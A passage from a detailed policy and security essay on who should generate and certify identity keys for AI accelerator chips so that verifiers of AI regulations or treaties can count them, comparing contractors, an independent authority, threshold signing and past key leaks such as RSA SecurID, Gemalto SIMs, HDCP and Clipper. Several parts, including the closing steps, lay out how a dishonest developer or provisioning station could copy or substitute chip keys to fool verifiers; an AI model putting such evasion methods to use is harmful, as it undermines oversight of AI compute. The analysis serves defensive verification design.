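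A developer may not need the contractor's agreement to copy keys, because the developer normally writes the test program. At UTAC, engineers who find something abnormal in a program stop and send the data to the customer, who corrects it. This catches mistakes, but the engineers might see nothing abnormal in a program that secretly copied keys, because it would be working as the customer intended.

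The test program also determines which dies fail. UTAC and ASE will return rejected dies to a client that asks for them. A dishonest developer could write a program that rejected some good dies, take them back without certificates and finish them elsewhere. The contractor's records would still balance, because they would list every missing chip as scrap. Someone might notice that there were too many rejects, but only if they knew how many to expect.

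### Which government the contractor answers to

TSMC and ASE are Taiwanese companies. AMD also lists ASE plants in China, Japan, Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. Amkor has its headquarters in the United States and factories in Asia, Europe and the United States, according to the conference organiser ISES. The government of any of these places could order a plant on its territory to sign something false or secretly hand over a signing key.

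How serious this is depends on the verifier. An American regulator checking Google might accept TSMC's signature, since Taiwan's government has no obvious reason to help Google hide chips, but it would probably still need Taiwan's cooperation to inspect the test floor. A treaty between the United States and China would be much harder to verify this way. China would have little reason to trust an American contractor, and might suspect that Taiwan, which relies on American military support, would help Washington conceal chips. The United States could similarly distrust certificates from a plant in China.

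Taiwan's government also takes a direct interest in TSMC. *Taiwan Government Looks to Protect TSMC Tech from US*, a Tom's Hardware article written before TSMC's Arizona factory opened, reports on an official team for protecting the company's technology. It wasn't clear then whether the government would require stronger security at TSMC. Such rules could restrict what foreign inspectors may see in a factory, even if nobody in the government wanted to interfere with chip identities.

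Google reportedly plans to add suppliers, which would make verification harder. A verifier would then have to assess contractors in at least three countries, and the advantage of a single procedure for everyone would shrink.

### Countersigning as a smaller role

A contractor doesn't have to be the sole issuer. It could countersign, which means adding its own signature to an identity that the developer also certifies. The two signatures would make different claims. The developer would confirm that the chip is of the stated type, and the contractor would confirm that the key came from a physical chip on its equipment. One way to arrange it would be:

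1. The contractor approves the provisioning program, including any code that runs on the chip, and prevents changes that it hasn't seen.
2. The station sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with its new private key. This closes the gap in Intel's procedure.
3. The contractor's HSM signs a short statement that contains the public key, the die's identifier and the date. The contractor keeps a copy.
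4. The developer's issuer signs the ordinary certificate.
5. The verifier accepts only identities with both signatures, and checks the contractor's with a public key that it obtained from the contractor.

This wouldn't require a new kind of factory. In the CHIPS Alliance sequence, the tester already forwards each chip's request to an HSM for signing, and it could forward the same request to a second HSM that belongs to the contractor. The challenge in step 2 would have to be added.

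The developer would give up little, because it would keep its own issuer, its power to revoke certificates and its secrets. A dishonest contractor therefore couldn't create a TPU identity alone. If someone stole the contractor's signing key, they would still need the developer's key, so the theft would do less damage.

The verifier would know that there were no more countersigned identities than chips the contractor had put on its testers, unless the contractor lied. The contractor's records of them would also give a list that the developer didn't control, which somebody could compare with the number of wafers. But if a developer injected a key and kept a copy, the chip would answer the challenge correctly and the contractor would still sign. A developer could also privately run a chip that never went to the station and so had no countersignature.

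This arrangement works only if the contractor first checks the developer's program. If it runs whatever program arrives, its signature confirms only that the program reported success. To check the program, the contractor would need engineers who understood the code well enough to reject it, and a contract that let them do so without losing the order. Amkor, UTAC and ASE currently leave this checking to their customers.

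## The case for an independent authority

A contractor that depends on a developer's orders may hesitate to reject the developer's provisioning program. An independent authority would lose no revenue by rejecting it. The authority could be a national regulator, an industry body or an inspectorate that several governments run together, and it could employ engineers to read provisioning code. But an authority doesn't normally handle chips, so it would need a role on the test floor. Some possible roles would give it more power than a verifier needs or a developer should accept.

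### Four roles for an outside body

In the lightest role, the authority only accredits the process. It writes rules for provisioning, inspects each plant and its procedures before production starts, and inspects them again every year or two, much as the GSMA does for SIMs. Between visits, it has to assume that the plant is still following the procedures.

An authority that witnesses provisioning keeps its own staff on the test floor. They count the chips and watch for anything irregular, but they can't see a secret leave a chip. Their most useful check is to compare the fingerprint of the program on the station with the fingerprint of the version the authority's engineers have read.

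A more powerful authority signs certificates for keys that the chips themselves generate. It can be the only issuer or countersign identities that the developer also certifies.

In its largest role, the authority generates the keys in its own HSM and loads them into the chips. It can then be sure that the keys are strong and unique, even if it distrusts the chips' random-number generators. But it then knows every chip's secret key, and critics of the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s, objected to this kind of official access.

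The table shows how each role relates to the five powers over a chip's identity.

| Role | Which of the five powers it brings | What the authority knows | What it can prevent | How it could abuse the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accrediting the process | None | Whether the procedure was sound at the last audit | A procedure with a visible way to copy secrets | Pass a friendly company's plant or fail a rival's |
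| Witnessing on the floor | None, but it watches whoever runs the station | Which program ran and how many chips went through | Use of an unapproved program | Leak trade secrets or ignore fraud |
| Countersigning | A share in signing certificates | Each chip's public key and identifier | An identity that the developer certifies alone | Refuse or delay signatures |
| Signing alone | Signing certificates | Each chip's public key and identifier | A certificate from any other issuer | Certify false identities |
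| Generating the keys | Knowing the device secret | Every chip's secret | Weak or repeated keys | Answer challenges in place of any chip |

An authority that signs the identity keys also gets a list of every key it has signed, so it could easily keep the register. None of these roles gives it control of firmware.

If a chip can make its own key, it seems unwise for the authority to generate the key instead. Doing so would give only some protection against a weak generator in the chip, and the authority could then impersonate the whole fleet.

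### Why countersigning needs no secrets

To countersign, the authority challenges the chip and checks the answer with the public key, just as a verifier would. For the toy chip from earlier, it would then sign a short statement that the key "33 and 3" belongs to the die with a certain serial number. It never needs or handles the private key, 7.

A thief who broke into the authority's systems would find only public keys and a signing key that can't create an acceptable identity alone.

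It is harder to confirm that the answer came from the chip. A contractor's tester touches the chip, but an authority in another city has to send its challenge over somebody else's network. A server on that network with its own key pair could answer for a chip that doesn't exist. The authority would therefore need a sealed device on the test floor, wired directly to the contacts that touch each chip. Google's Scribe shows that such a device is practical, and an authority could install its own next to the developer's. Staff would still have to check occasionally that nobody had rerouted the wires.

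Like a contractor that countersigns, the authority would have to check the provisioning program for ways to copy keys, or trust someone else to check it.

### Two signatures out of three, or all three

The developer, the foundry and the authority could share the power to sign under a two-of-three rule, so that any two of them can certify a chip. Each could have a separate key, and the verifier would check for two signatures. Or they could use threshold signing, in which each has a share of one key and any two can produce a single signature.

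Google's quorum rule raised a similar problem, and the example there hid a secret on a straight line. Whoever draws the line learns the secret. Threshold signing lets the parties use the key without ever putting it together. Suppose the signing key is 7, again with the public key 33 and 3, and someone splits it into 2, 4 and 1.

1. The developer gets the pieces 2 and 4, the foundry gets 4 and 1, and the authority gets 1 and 2. Each party lacks one piece, and any two have all three.
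2. The developer and the authority want to sign a certificate whose fingerprint is 4. The developer adds its pieces to get 6 and raises 4 to the 6th power. That gives 4,096, which leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 33.
3. The authority uses the piece that the developer lacks. It raises 4 to the power of 1, which gives 4.
4. They multiply 4 by 4 and get 16, which is the signature that the whole key would have made.

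With numbers this small, either party could guess the piece it lacks. Real pieces are hundreds of digits long, and the partial results don't reveal them. But whoever splits the key at the start could keep a copy of it. The three parties can avoid this by creating the pieces jointly, which is more complicated but means that nobody ever has the whole key.

Separate keys are simpler than a threshold signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use them to approve firmware for FlexHEGs, the secure processors that would sit next to AI chips. The processor has a list of authorised signers and their public keys, and it accepts an update once it has counted valid signatures from k different signers. Separate signatures also show who signed, which would help a verifier find out who approved a false identity. A threshold signature usually looks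 the same whichever two parties made it.

Under a two-of-three rule, any two parties can block a certificate or collude to issue one, but no single party can do either. The developer and the foundry could certify a key on a server without the authority's knowledge, and the foundry and the authority could create an identity for a TPU that Google never ordered. If one party loses its share, the other two can still issue certificates, but both must sign every one until they replace the lost share. A thief would need to steal two shares to sign anything.

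If the verifier requires all three signatures, any one party can block a certificate, and fraud requires all three. Losing one share of a split key would stop new certificates until the parties created another key and every verifier accepted it. With separate keys, only the party that lost its key would have to replace it. Losing a firmware-signing key is worse, because the chips contain the public half that checks its signatures. Richardson warns that a manufacturer in that position might have to recall every device.

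The choice between the two rules depends on whom the verifier suspects. Suppose the developer wants to cheat, and the foundry and the authority each have an independent 10% chance of going along with it. Also suppose each of the three is unable to sign 1% of the time, for instance because of a power cut.

| Signatures that the verifier requires | Chance that the developer gets a false identity | Time in a year when nobody can certify chips |
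|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 19% | Under 3 hours |
| The developer's and the authority's | 10% | About 7 days |
| All three | 1% | About 11 days |

The percentages are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend on them. A two-of-three rule is worse for this verifier than requiring the authority's signature, because the developer needs only one of the other two signers to cooperate. The rule suits a company that wants to guard its own key against theft and loss. A verifier that suspects the company should ask for all three signatures and accept the interruptions, since finished chips can wait a few days for their certificates.

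### What the proposals for AI treaties leave open

Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have thought about how several parties could share control of a chip, but they have focused mostly on the period after it leaves the factory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, considers a very hard case, in which a government may coordinate the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the users against the verifier. Its appendix on security names two problems with keys when nobody trusts the designer or the manufacturer: how to generate the keys securely, and how to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates.

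Baker and colleagues think the answer to abuse of that authority is a secure way to revoke keys, so that a stolen key doesn't create a permanent weakness. Revocation is a standard feature of such systems, but it helps only once somebody has discovered the abuse, and only if that person can revoke the key without the designer's consent. They don't discuss who that would be. In the appendix, they name secure key generation as a challenge but don't assign the job to anybody.

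The FlexHEG proposals are more specific about firmware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a processor that accepts an update only if k of n authorised parties have signed it. The paper presents the technology as a substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements usually lack. But all the parties would still have to trust the factory that makes the processor. Petrie and colleagues say the supply chain would need monitoring "to the satisfaction of all relevant parties" and suggest random inspections, but give no details.

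*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) supplies many of those details and comes closest to a job description for an authority. An international body, the main member states or both would oversee production of the processors. Their measures could include these:

- Factory machines would make only the approved design unless a representative of the body authorised another.
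- Somebody other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and chance would decide which test site each one went to.
- Each major bloc of states would have a person on site at all times, and cameras would cover the rest.
- About one finished device in a thousand would go through much longer tests. For some of these, laboratories would image the chip in detail to compare it with the design.

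The sampling works better than the small fraction suggests. If an attacker slips n altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

- chance of including one = 1 − 0.999^n

This comes to 63% for 1,000 altered devices and over 99% for 5,000. The laboratory still has to notice the alteration. The method can't find a false identity that exists only on a server, because there is no device to sample.

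These production measures don't include creating or certifying identity keys. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* does say that the public keys of the states that approve firmware would go into the processor "during assembly", but it doesn't specify who would install them. Whoever did could install keys of their own choosing, and the processor would then accept firmware approved by the wrong governments. A quorum for updates is therefore only as trustworthy as the people who set up the chip, and none of these proposals settles who they should be.

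One of the firmware rules could be useful for provisioning, however. In the basic FlexHEG arrangement, every approver has to sign a new update, and each update expires after a set time, perhaps three months. A majority can extend the current update, so a single approver can't shut down the system by refusing to sign. Provisioning could work the same way. All three parties would have to approve any change to the program on the test floor, but any two could keep the approved version running.

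### How cable modems and smart-home devices get their certificates

Two industries already run certificate systems that cover devices from many competing manufacturers.

Cable companies needed one because pirates were cloning modems to steal internet service. CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation, chose the security company VeriSign to run the root at the top of the chain, according to Next TV's *CableLabs Picks VeriSign to Safeguard Modems*. As the cable-technology firm Excentis describes it, the system for the DOCSIS modem standard works like this:

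1. CableLabs' root signs a certificate for each approved manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate for each modem, and installs it during production along with the modem's private key.
3. When a customer plugs the modem in, it sends both certificates to the cable company's equipment, which traces them back to the root.

Manufacturers have to qualify to issue their own certificates. Cablefax, a trade publication, reports that Motorola passed a "rigorous audit process" of its certificate system in San Diego before it could do so. Manufacturers can also order certificates in bulk. CableLabs' *Digital Certificate Issuance Service* lists issuing authorities from DigiCert, Sectigo and Aurora Networks as well as CableLabs' own.

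Matter, a standard for smart-home devices such as lights and locks, has several roots. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, approves selected organisations as root issuers, and one of its committees sets their policy (Nordic Semiconductor, *Matter Device Attestation*). An issuer that serves other companies must first pass an "exhaustive audit" against the Alliance's rules (Connectivity Standards Alliance, *Product Attestation Authorities*). Every device needs its own certificate and private key, and the certificate has to go in at the factory because it can't change later (Silicon Labs, *Matter Device Attestation*). When someone adds a device to their home network, the app or hub they use checks the certificate.

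Companies also sell device certificates as a service. DigiCert (2022) announced that it was the first root issuer approved for Matter. SSL.com, another approved issuer, advertises in *Matter Certificates* that it can supply one certificate per device over the internet, at the speed of a production line. An authority for AI chips could therefore buy most of the signing technology ready-made.

But the certificates show less than an AI verifier would want. A DOCSIS certificate shows that an approved manufacturer vouches for the modem. According to the chip company NXP, Matter certificates are meant to ensure that only compliant products from legitimate vendors can join a home network. Neither kind shows whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the key or how many devices it made. In the cable system, a manufacturer with its own certificate signs the certificates for its own products, so the outside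 body does little more than accredit the manufacturer. If an AI authority copied that arrangement, it would accredit Google, and Google would vouch for its own TPUs.

Delegation also makes mistakes more damaging. When someone compromises a manufacturer's certificate in the European version of DOCSIS, the root revokes it. Cable companies should then reject every modem certified under it, which also cuts off honest customers, as Excentis' *Revoked EuroDOCSIS Manufacturer Certificates* points out. A regulator that revoked Google's only issuer would similarly be unable to verify any genuine TPU. Separate keys for each provisioning station, like those in Google's Scribes, would limit the damage.

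An outside issuer may also face commercial pressure. While VeriSign ran the cable industry's root, it had contracts with three modem manufacturers, including Toshiba. A competitor quoted in Next TV's *Verisign Gets Root-Security Assignment* said "the money in this market" would come from equipping manufacturers to issue certificates. Matter's commercial issuers also sell to device manufacturers, but they have many possible customers. An issuer for in-house AI chips would have only a handful, each important. To be independent, it would need funding from governments or from a levy on all developers.

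The most important difference is that the checker in both industries controls something the device needs. A cable company can make a modem without a certificate useless by keeping it off the network. A TPU without a certificate still works in Google's own data centre, so a regulator would need some other way to make the certificate matter. One possibility is for the foundry to stop making new chips for a developer that fails verification.

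### What it would cost and how much it would slow production

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for an AI-chip authority, but a rough one is possible. Suppose TPUs pass through five plants, and each of three blocs of states keeps one inspector at every plant around the clock. It takes about five people to staff one post all week, so the authority needs 75 inspectors. At $300,000 each, including travel and support, they cost $22.5 million a year. If the authority samples one chip in a thousand from an annual output of 7 million, it tests 7,000. If detailed imaging destroys a tenth of those and each costs $10,000 to make, that adds $7 million. The total is a little over $4 a chip, not counting laboratories or engineers to read code.

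Four dollars is 0.04% of $10,000. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would find extra costs of 1–2% significant in ordinary circumstances and might accept 5% to satisfy regulations. But inspectors cost the same however many chips they watch. A developer that made only 100,000 chips a year and paid for the inspectors alone would pay $225 a chip, so developers that use the same plants would need to share the bill.

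The rules also have to be kept up to date. CableLabs' website lists 18 versions of its certificate policy for the newer DOCSIS system between 2017 and 2025. An authority for AI chips would probably have to revise its policy at least as often, since new chip designs come out every year or so.

Signing itself would hardly delay production. Seven million chips a year is one every four and a half seconds, which an ordinary server could easily handle. If the connection failed, the authority's device on the test floor could record each chip's answer to its challenge, and the authority could sign the certificates the next day.

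Changes to the test program are more of a problem. Test engineers adjust their programs to catch new faults, and a plant that had to wait a week for approval each time would lose a lot of output. The developer could avoid most of these delays by putting the provisioning steps in a separate, small program. The authority would review only that program, and the engineers could change the rest without approval. Bug fixes to the provisioning program would still involve some delay.

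### Who would give the authority its power, and who would limit it

No public body is known to have a mandate to certify AI chips' identities or to station inspectors at TSMC for that purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A related agreement on secure chips would start with unique identifiers and a register for the most advanced chips, then add custody records and random audits. States without a certified system of AI regulation couldn't import advanced chips, which would give the certificates some of the force that cable modem certificates have. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

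The small number of manufacturers would make the job easier. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Accreditation could also start without a treaty. Developers could set up an industry body like CableLabs or the Connectivity Standards Alliance if their customers asked for one. But it would have no right to inspect a company that stayed out, so it would be of limited use against a developer with something to hide.

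Governments would also have to agree on whom to trust. Baker and colleagues think that a country under inspection may find it easier to believe that a third party isn't there to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a third party takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major state. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. This might also work for inspectors on a test floor.

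An authority that was the only issuer could abuse its position by refusing certificates to one country's chips or certifying false identities for a government it favoured. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises a similar worry about firmware, which a group of states with enough votes could use to slow down chips used mainly by one rival. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, but in a certificate system a veto would also let each of them stop production for the others.

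Requiring the developer's countersignature limits the damage an authority can do, because the authority could still obstruct certification but couldn't certify nonexistent chips on its own. The parties could also set a deadline for each decision and require a written reason for every refusal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a system that only verifies claims gives governments no direct way to switch chips off. That protection disappears if the law requires a certificate to run a chip, because refusing one would then amount to a ban.

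An authority would have difficulty proving its own honesty. Petrie and Aarne observe that anyone can show a signature to prove that a party signed something, but proving that the party didn't sign would probably take hardware evidence from every device that contains the key. An authority accused of certifying extra chips would face the same problem, unless verifiers accepted only certificates that appeared in a public log.

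### Dependence on the developer's design

Even an honest authority supervises a chip that the developer designed. A chip with a rigged random-number generator, or a hidden circuit that reveals the secret later, would still answer the authority's challenge correctly. The authority would also have to track the scrapped dies, in case the developer's test program rejected working ones.

Baker and colleagues say that if the designer is untrusted, a verifier must confirm that the manufactured chip matches the published design, that the design contains no backdoor, and that the security block is connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. Laboratories can do part of this by stripping a chip layer by layer and scanning each layer under an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies at once or scanning only the security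 block. Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of a treaty. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found little or no work on most of the specific research problems they list, and many of the security experts they interviewed said that such scenarios differed from the ones they usually consider.

Open designs reduce the problem. If TPUs use Caliptra as published, an authority can read the design of the block that makes the key and compare sample chips with it. The authority would have to do the same for whatever the developer added around that block, and the design of those additions may be secret.

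The authority could also avoid relying on the developer's circuit by certifying a separate processor, a FlexHEG, next to each AI chip. The FlexHEG's design would be public, and the authority could have a supplier it trusted build the processor and could supervise its provisioning from the start. Someone would still have to make sure that each FlexHEG stayed attached to a working AI chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in FlexHEGs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development by chipmakers to displace other chips in the most advanced AI work. They think that processors added to existing machines could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach from the chips they were supposed to monitor.

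## How much a retained copy of the key matters

Anyone who generates a chip's secret outside the chip can keep a copy, whether they work for the developer, a contractor or an authority. There doesn't appear to be a public case of someone misusing a copied AI-chip key, but there are precedents with other devices, whose secrets have been stored by the million. Thieves took stored secrets from the makers of login tokens and phone SIMs, and a video-protection scheme failed when its one master key leaked. The US government also openly planned to keep a copy of the key in every Clipper chip.

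### Theft of stored secrets

RSA, an American security company, sold SecurID tokens, small fobs that display a six-digit code for logging in. The code changes every minute or so, and the computer that checks it does the same calculation as the fob, as Peter Bernard Ladkin (2021), in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, explains. In outline:

- code = F(seed, current time)

Each fob has a secret number called a seed. The computer needs the same seed to check the fob's codes, so at least two copies have to exist. RSA also kept its own copies. Someone who stole those might be able to clone the fobs and log in as their owners, according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*.

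In March 2011 RSA told customers in an open letter that it had found an "extremely sophisticated" attack in progress. The company warned that information stolen in the attack might weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack, but said the information didn't enable a successful direct attack on any customer (Krebs on Security, 2011). In June RSA confirmed that attackers had used the information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*. Ladkin attributes the theft to a Chinese state actor.

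RSA then offered new tokens to "virtually every customer". About 40 million were in use, and replacing them all would have cost $52 million at one analyst's estimate of $1.30 each, according to eWEEK's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. Dark Reading's *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* notes that even RSA's June letter didn't explain exactly what the attackers had taken. Customers therefore had to decide whether to replace their tokens without knowing which ones the attackers could copy.

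A phone's SIM card also shares a secret key with the mobile operator's computer that checks it. The French-Dutch company Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, burned a key into each card and sent the operator a file of the same keys. The Intercept (2015) reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that the British agency GCHQ and the American NSA had been stealing such files on their way to operators.

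According to GCHQ's documents, many SIM makers sent the files by email or ordinary file transfer, with weak encryption or occasionally none. In one two-week trial, GCHQ read the emails of 130 people and collected nearly 8,000 keys. In another, it collected 85,000 from six email addresses. By June 2010 it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia. With the keys, the agencies could decrypt calls, including ones they had recorded earlier, without leaving a trace on the operator's network. GCHQ also claimed to have broken into Gemalto itself, writing on one slide that "we believe we have their entire network".

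Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the report. It accepted that an operation by the two agencies had probably happened, and described two sophisticated intrusions that it had detected in 2010. In June someone had tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July someone had sent an operator fake Gemalto emails with a malicious attachment. But it denied that there had been a massive theft of its keys:

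- The intruders had reached only its office networks, which don't store SIM keys.
- It had widely introduced a secure transfer system by 2010, with rare exceptions.
- Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges counted in one GCHQ table came from SIM suppliers, and Gemalto had never sold cards to the Somali operator.
- Stolen keys would work only against older 2G networks, not 3G or 4G.

Several experts rejected this account in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015). Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox IT, said a true forensic investigation wasn't possible in that time. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the claim about 3G and 4G flatly incorrect, because "no encryption mechanism stands up to key theft".

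According to both accounts, the agencies went after keys in transit. The accounts differ on whether anyone got into the systems that made the keys, and the question is unsettled. Gemalto's failure to find a deeper intrusion is weak evidence that there was none, since skilled spies might leave no traces, but the slide could also have been an empty boast. The Intercept's totals cover several suppliers and operators, so they don't show how many of the stolen keys were Gemalto's.

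Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards after the report. Gemalto decided not to sue, and its chief executive, Olivier Piou, said its conclusions would be difficult to prove legally.

Neither RSA nor Gemalto is known to have misused a customer's key. Both held copies for ordinary business reasons, and a government wanted those copies. An AI-chip contractor could be just as honest and still lose its keys to a government that is party to a treaty.

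### One master key behind all the others

HDCP encrypts video on the cable between devices such as a disc player and a television, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that a central authority has a master key, which it uses to compute each device's private key from that device's public key. A manufacturer can't make a working key pair without the authority's help.

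Here is a toy version in which the master key is the three numbers 2, 5 and 3, and each public key is a pair of numbers, x and y. The authority computes a private key this way:

- private key = (2x + 5y, 5x + 3y)

1. The player's public key is (1, 2), so its private key is (12, 11).
2. The television's public key is (3, 1), so its private key is (11, 18).
3. The devices exchange public keys. The player multiplies its private numbers by the television's public ones and adds the results: 12 × 3 + 11 × 1 = 47.
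4. The television does the same with its own private key and gets 11 × 1 + 18 × 2 = 47. Both can now use 47 to encrypt the video, although neither sent it over the cable.

Anyone who has 2, 5 and 3 can compute the private key of every device. Someone who extracts the keys from this player and this television can also work backwards to 2, 5 and 3 with school algebra. The real scheme uses more and larger numbers, so recovering them takes keys from more devices. Princeton CITP notes that Crosby and colleagues showed in 2001 how to recover the real master key from a modest number of key pairs.

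In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed within days that the key was genuine but was still investigating how anyone had got it, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. The leak may have come from a stolen copy or from a calculation like the one above. Either way, anybody could now decrypt the video or make keys for unlicensed devices.

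Intel kept HDCP anyway. It pointed to the large number of licensed devices already in use and said it could take legal action against anyone who sold a device that exploited the leak (TechSpot's *Intel leaked HDCP master key is real but its no big deal*). The threat of legal action would be less useful to a verifier of AI chips, because a company that sells an illegal video recorder has to advertise it, while a developer could use copied keys on a server that no outsider sees.

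HDCP failed because its keys all depended on one secret, and a provisioning scheme could have the same weakness. Suppose a station injects secrets that it computes from a master key and each chip's serial number:

- device secret = KDF(master key, serial number)

If the company derived each chip's key from a master key using a good key derivation function, nobody could work back from a few chips to the master key, so the scheme would be stronger than HDCP. It would also spare the company from keeping a database of secrets. But anyone who kept a copy of the master key could regenerate every chip's key. The master key would be short enough to write on a slip of paper, so an inspector who watched the company wipe its disks would learn almost nothing about whether a copy survived.

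### Clipper's officially held copies

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but still let officials with legal authority for a wiretap decrypt them. Each chip had an 80-bit secret called a unit key, which gave access to everything the chip encrypted. The government planned to split a copy of this key between two "escrow agents", the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury.

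The split used an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. If the unit key is 1011 and a random part is 0110, the other part is 1101. Anyone with both parts can XOR them to get 1011 back, but one part alone reveals nothing about the key.

Splitting a key protects it in storage, but in this scheme the whole key had to exist first. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, describes the original plan:

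1. An agent from each escrow agency enters a vault at Mykotronx, the company that programs the chips. Each types an 80-bit seed into a laptop.
2. The laptop combines the two seeds with each chip's serial number to compute both parts of its unit key, and then the key itself.
3. The parts go onto two floppy disks, one for each agency. A third disk has the complete unit keys, and the equipment uses it to program about 300 chips in a session.
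4. The agents take their two disks away, and everything else is discarded. Someone may destroy the laptop too.

In *More technical details*, Steven Bellovin (1993) objected that anyone who knew both seeds could apparently rebuild the unit keys. He added that the two agencies couldn't generate their parts separately, because the calculation needed both seeds. If someone in the vault had kept the seeds, storing the parts securely at two agencies would not have protected the keys.

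The government had changed the procedure by 1994. Smid, who managed the programme, and Denning, an outside reviewer, describe the new version in *Key Escrowing Today*. A workstation now mixed the seeds with characters that the officers typed during the session, so someone with only the seeds couldn't rebuild the keys. An officer from each agency had to be in the vault, and if either left, everybody had to leave. The workstation encrypted the key parts before writing them to disk. Afterwards, the officers ran a program to erase the keys and locked the hard disks in a safe with two locks.

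These were serious precautions, but the workstation still computed every complete key. It never displayed the keys, so the officers couldn't learn them, but they also couldn't see what the software did with them. The officers could testify that nobody had carried out an extra disk, but for everything else they had to trust the program. When Denning and Smid wrote, the government was still planning a formal board to approve changes to that software, although it had been programming chips since September 1993.

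Clipper failed without any well-known theft of its escrowed keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users avoid the government's access, but in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) he writes that he thinks the plan would have failed anyway. The growing database of keys would have been an attractive target, and Clipper needed special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt at almost no extra cost. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it, and the government had given up by the end of the decade.

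Clipper therefore doesn't prove that officials lose or abuse the keys they hold. Its stronger lesson is about trust, because people who objected to lawful access had reason to object even if the keys stayed secure. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, treats Clipper as a warning for AI chips because Clipper had a built-in back door. A copied identity key is a different kind of back door, because it lets its holder pose as the chip but doesn't directly decrypt anyone's data.

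### Holding secrets compared with signing certificates

Between them, the holders in these cases resemble all three candidates for provisioning AI chips. RSA held secrets for its own product, as a developer would. Gemalto made cards for operators, as a contractor would. HDCP had a central authority, and government agencies were to hold the Clipper keys. Nothing in these cases suggests that device secrets would be safe with any of the three, which is a reason not to let anyone generate or store them outside the chip.

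The SecurID and SIM cases are much weaker evidence against a party that only signs certificates for keys the chips have made. Checking a SecurID code or a SIM's answer requires the same secret that produced it, so a second copy was unavoidable. A verifier needs only the public half of an identity key, so the issuer can sign certificates without holding a secret from any chip.

An issuer does have one secret worth stealing, its own signing key. But the damage from losing it is different, and easier to repair.

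| | A thief steals stored device secrets | A thief steals a certificate-signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can do | Answer in place of genuine chips | Certify keys for chips that don't exist |
| What could expose it | Two devices answering with the same key | A certificate missing from an earlier, reliable register |
| What needs replacing | The secrets, which may mean the chips | The signing key and the certificates |

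The last row is expensive for AI chips. RSA could send out new fobs for about a dollar each. A chip with its secret locked in fuses can't be given a new secret, so the chip itself has to be replaced. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, replacing 100,000 of them would cost $1 billion. A server can easily issue 100,000 new certificates, provided somebody has a list of the genuine keys from before the theft. Requiring a countersignature would limit the damage further.

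If the issuer keeps no copy of the chips' keys, a verifier can let it sign without also letting it impersonate every chip. A dishonest issuer can still do harm, because it can certify false identities without stealing anything.

A copy of the key is most dangerous to a verifier when the developer has it. To fool the verifier, whoever uses the copy has to receive the verifier's challenge, which passes through a network the developer runs. A contractor or a foreign spy with a copy would normally need the developer's help, or would have to break into that network. A contractor's copy is therefore dangerous mainly because the developer might get hold of it.

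Copies held by others would also give a dishonest developer an excuse. Suppose a verifier finds two machines in different cities answering with the same key. The developer would struggle to explain this if the key had only ever existed inside one chip, but if a contractor once had a copy, the developer could blame a thief at the contractor's plant. The verifier may be unable to disprove that, just as Gemalto was unable to prove who had attacked it.

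The four cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often stored keys leak. Gemalto alone made about 2 billion SIMs a year, and most phone users presumably never suffered from a stolen key. None of the cases involved a manufacturer that secretly kept copies to deceive an inspector, which is what a treaty partner would fear most, so they don't show how likely a developer is to cheat. They do show how useful copies are to someone who has them, and that careful organisations lose them.

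### How a station could substitute a secret

If each chip makes its own secret, there is no key store to steal and no key file to intercept. But the verifier has to believe that the chip made the secret itself, rather than receiving it from the provisioning station. An attacker could defeat on-chip generation by rigging the random-number generator, or by substituting a secret made elsewhere, which works even if the generator is perfect.

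In Caliptra, the station asks the chip to generate a seed. If the fuses also accept a seed from outside, as they had to in the first version, a dishonest station can skip the request:

1. The station computes a number from a master key and the chip's serial number, and writes it into the fuses as the seed.
2. It locks that section of the fuses, as the normal procedure requires.
3. The chip derives its identity key from the seed and sends out a valid certificate request.
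4. The issuer sends a random challenge. The chip answers correctly, and the issuer signs.

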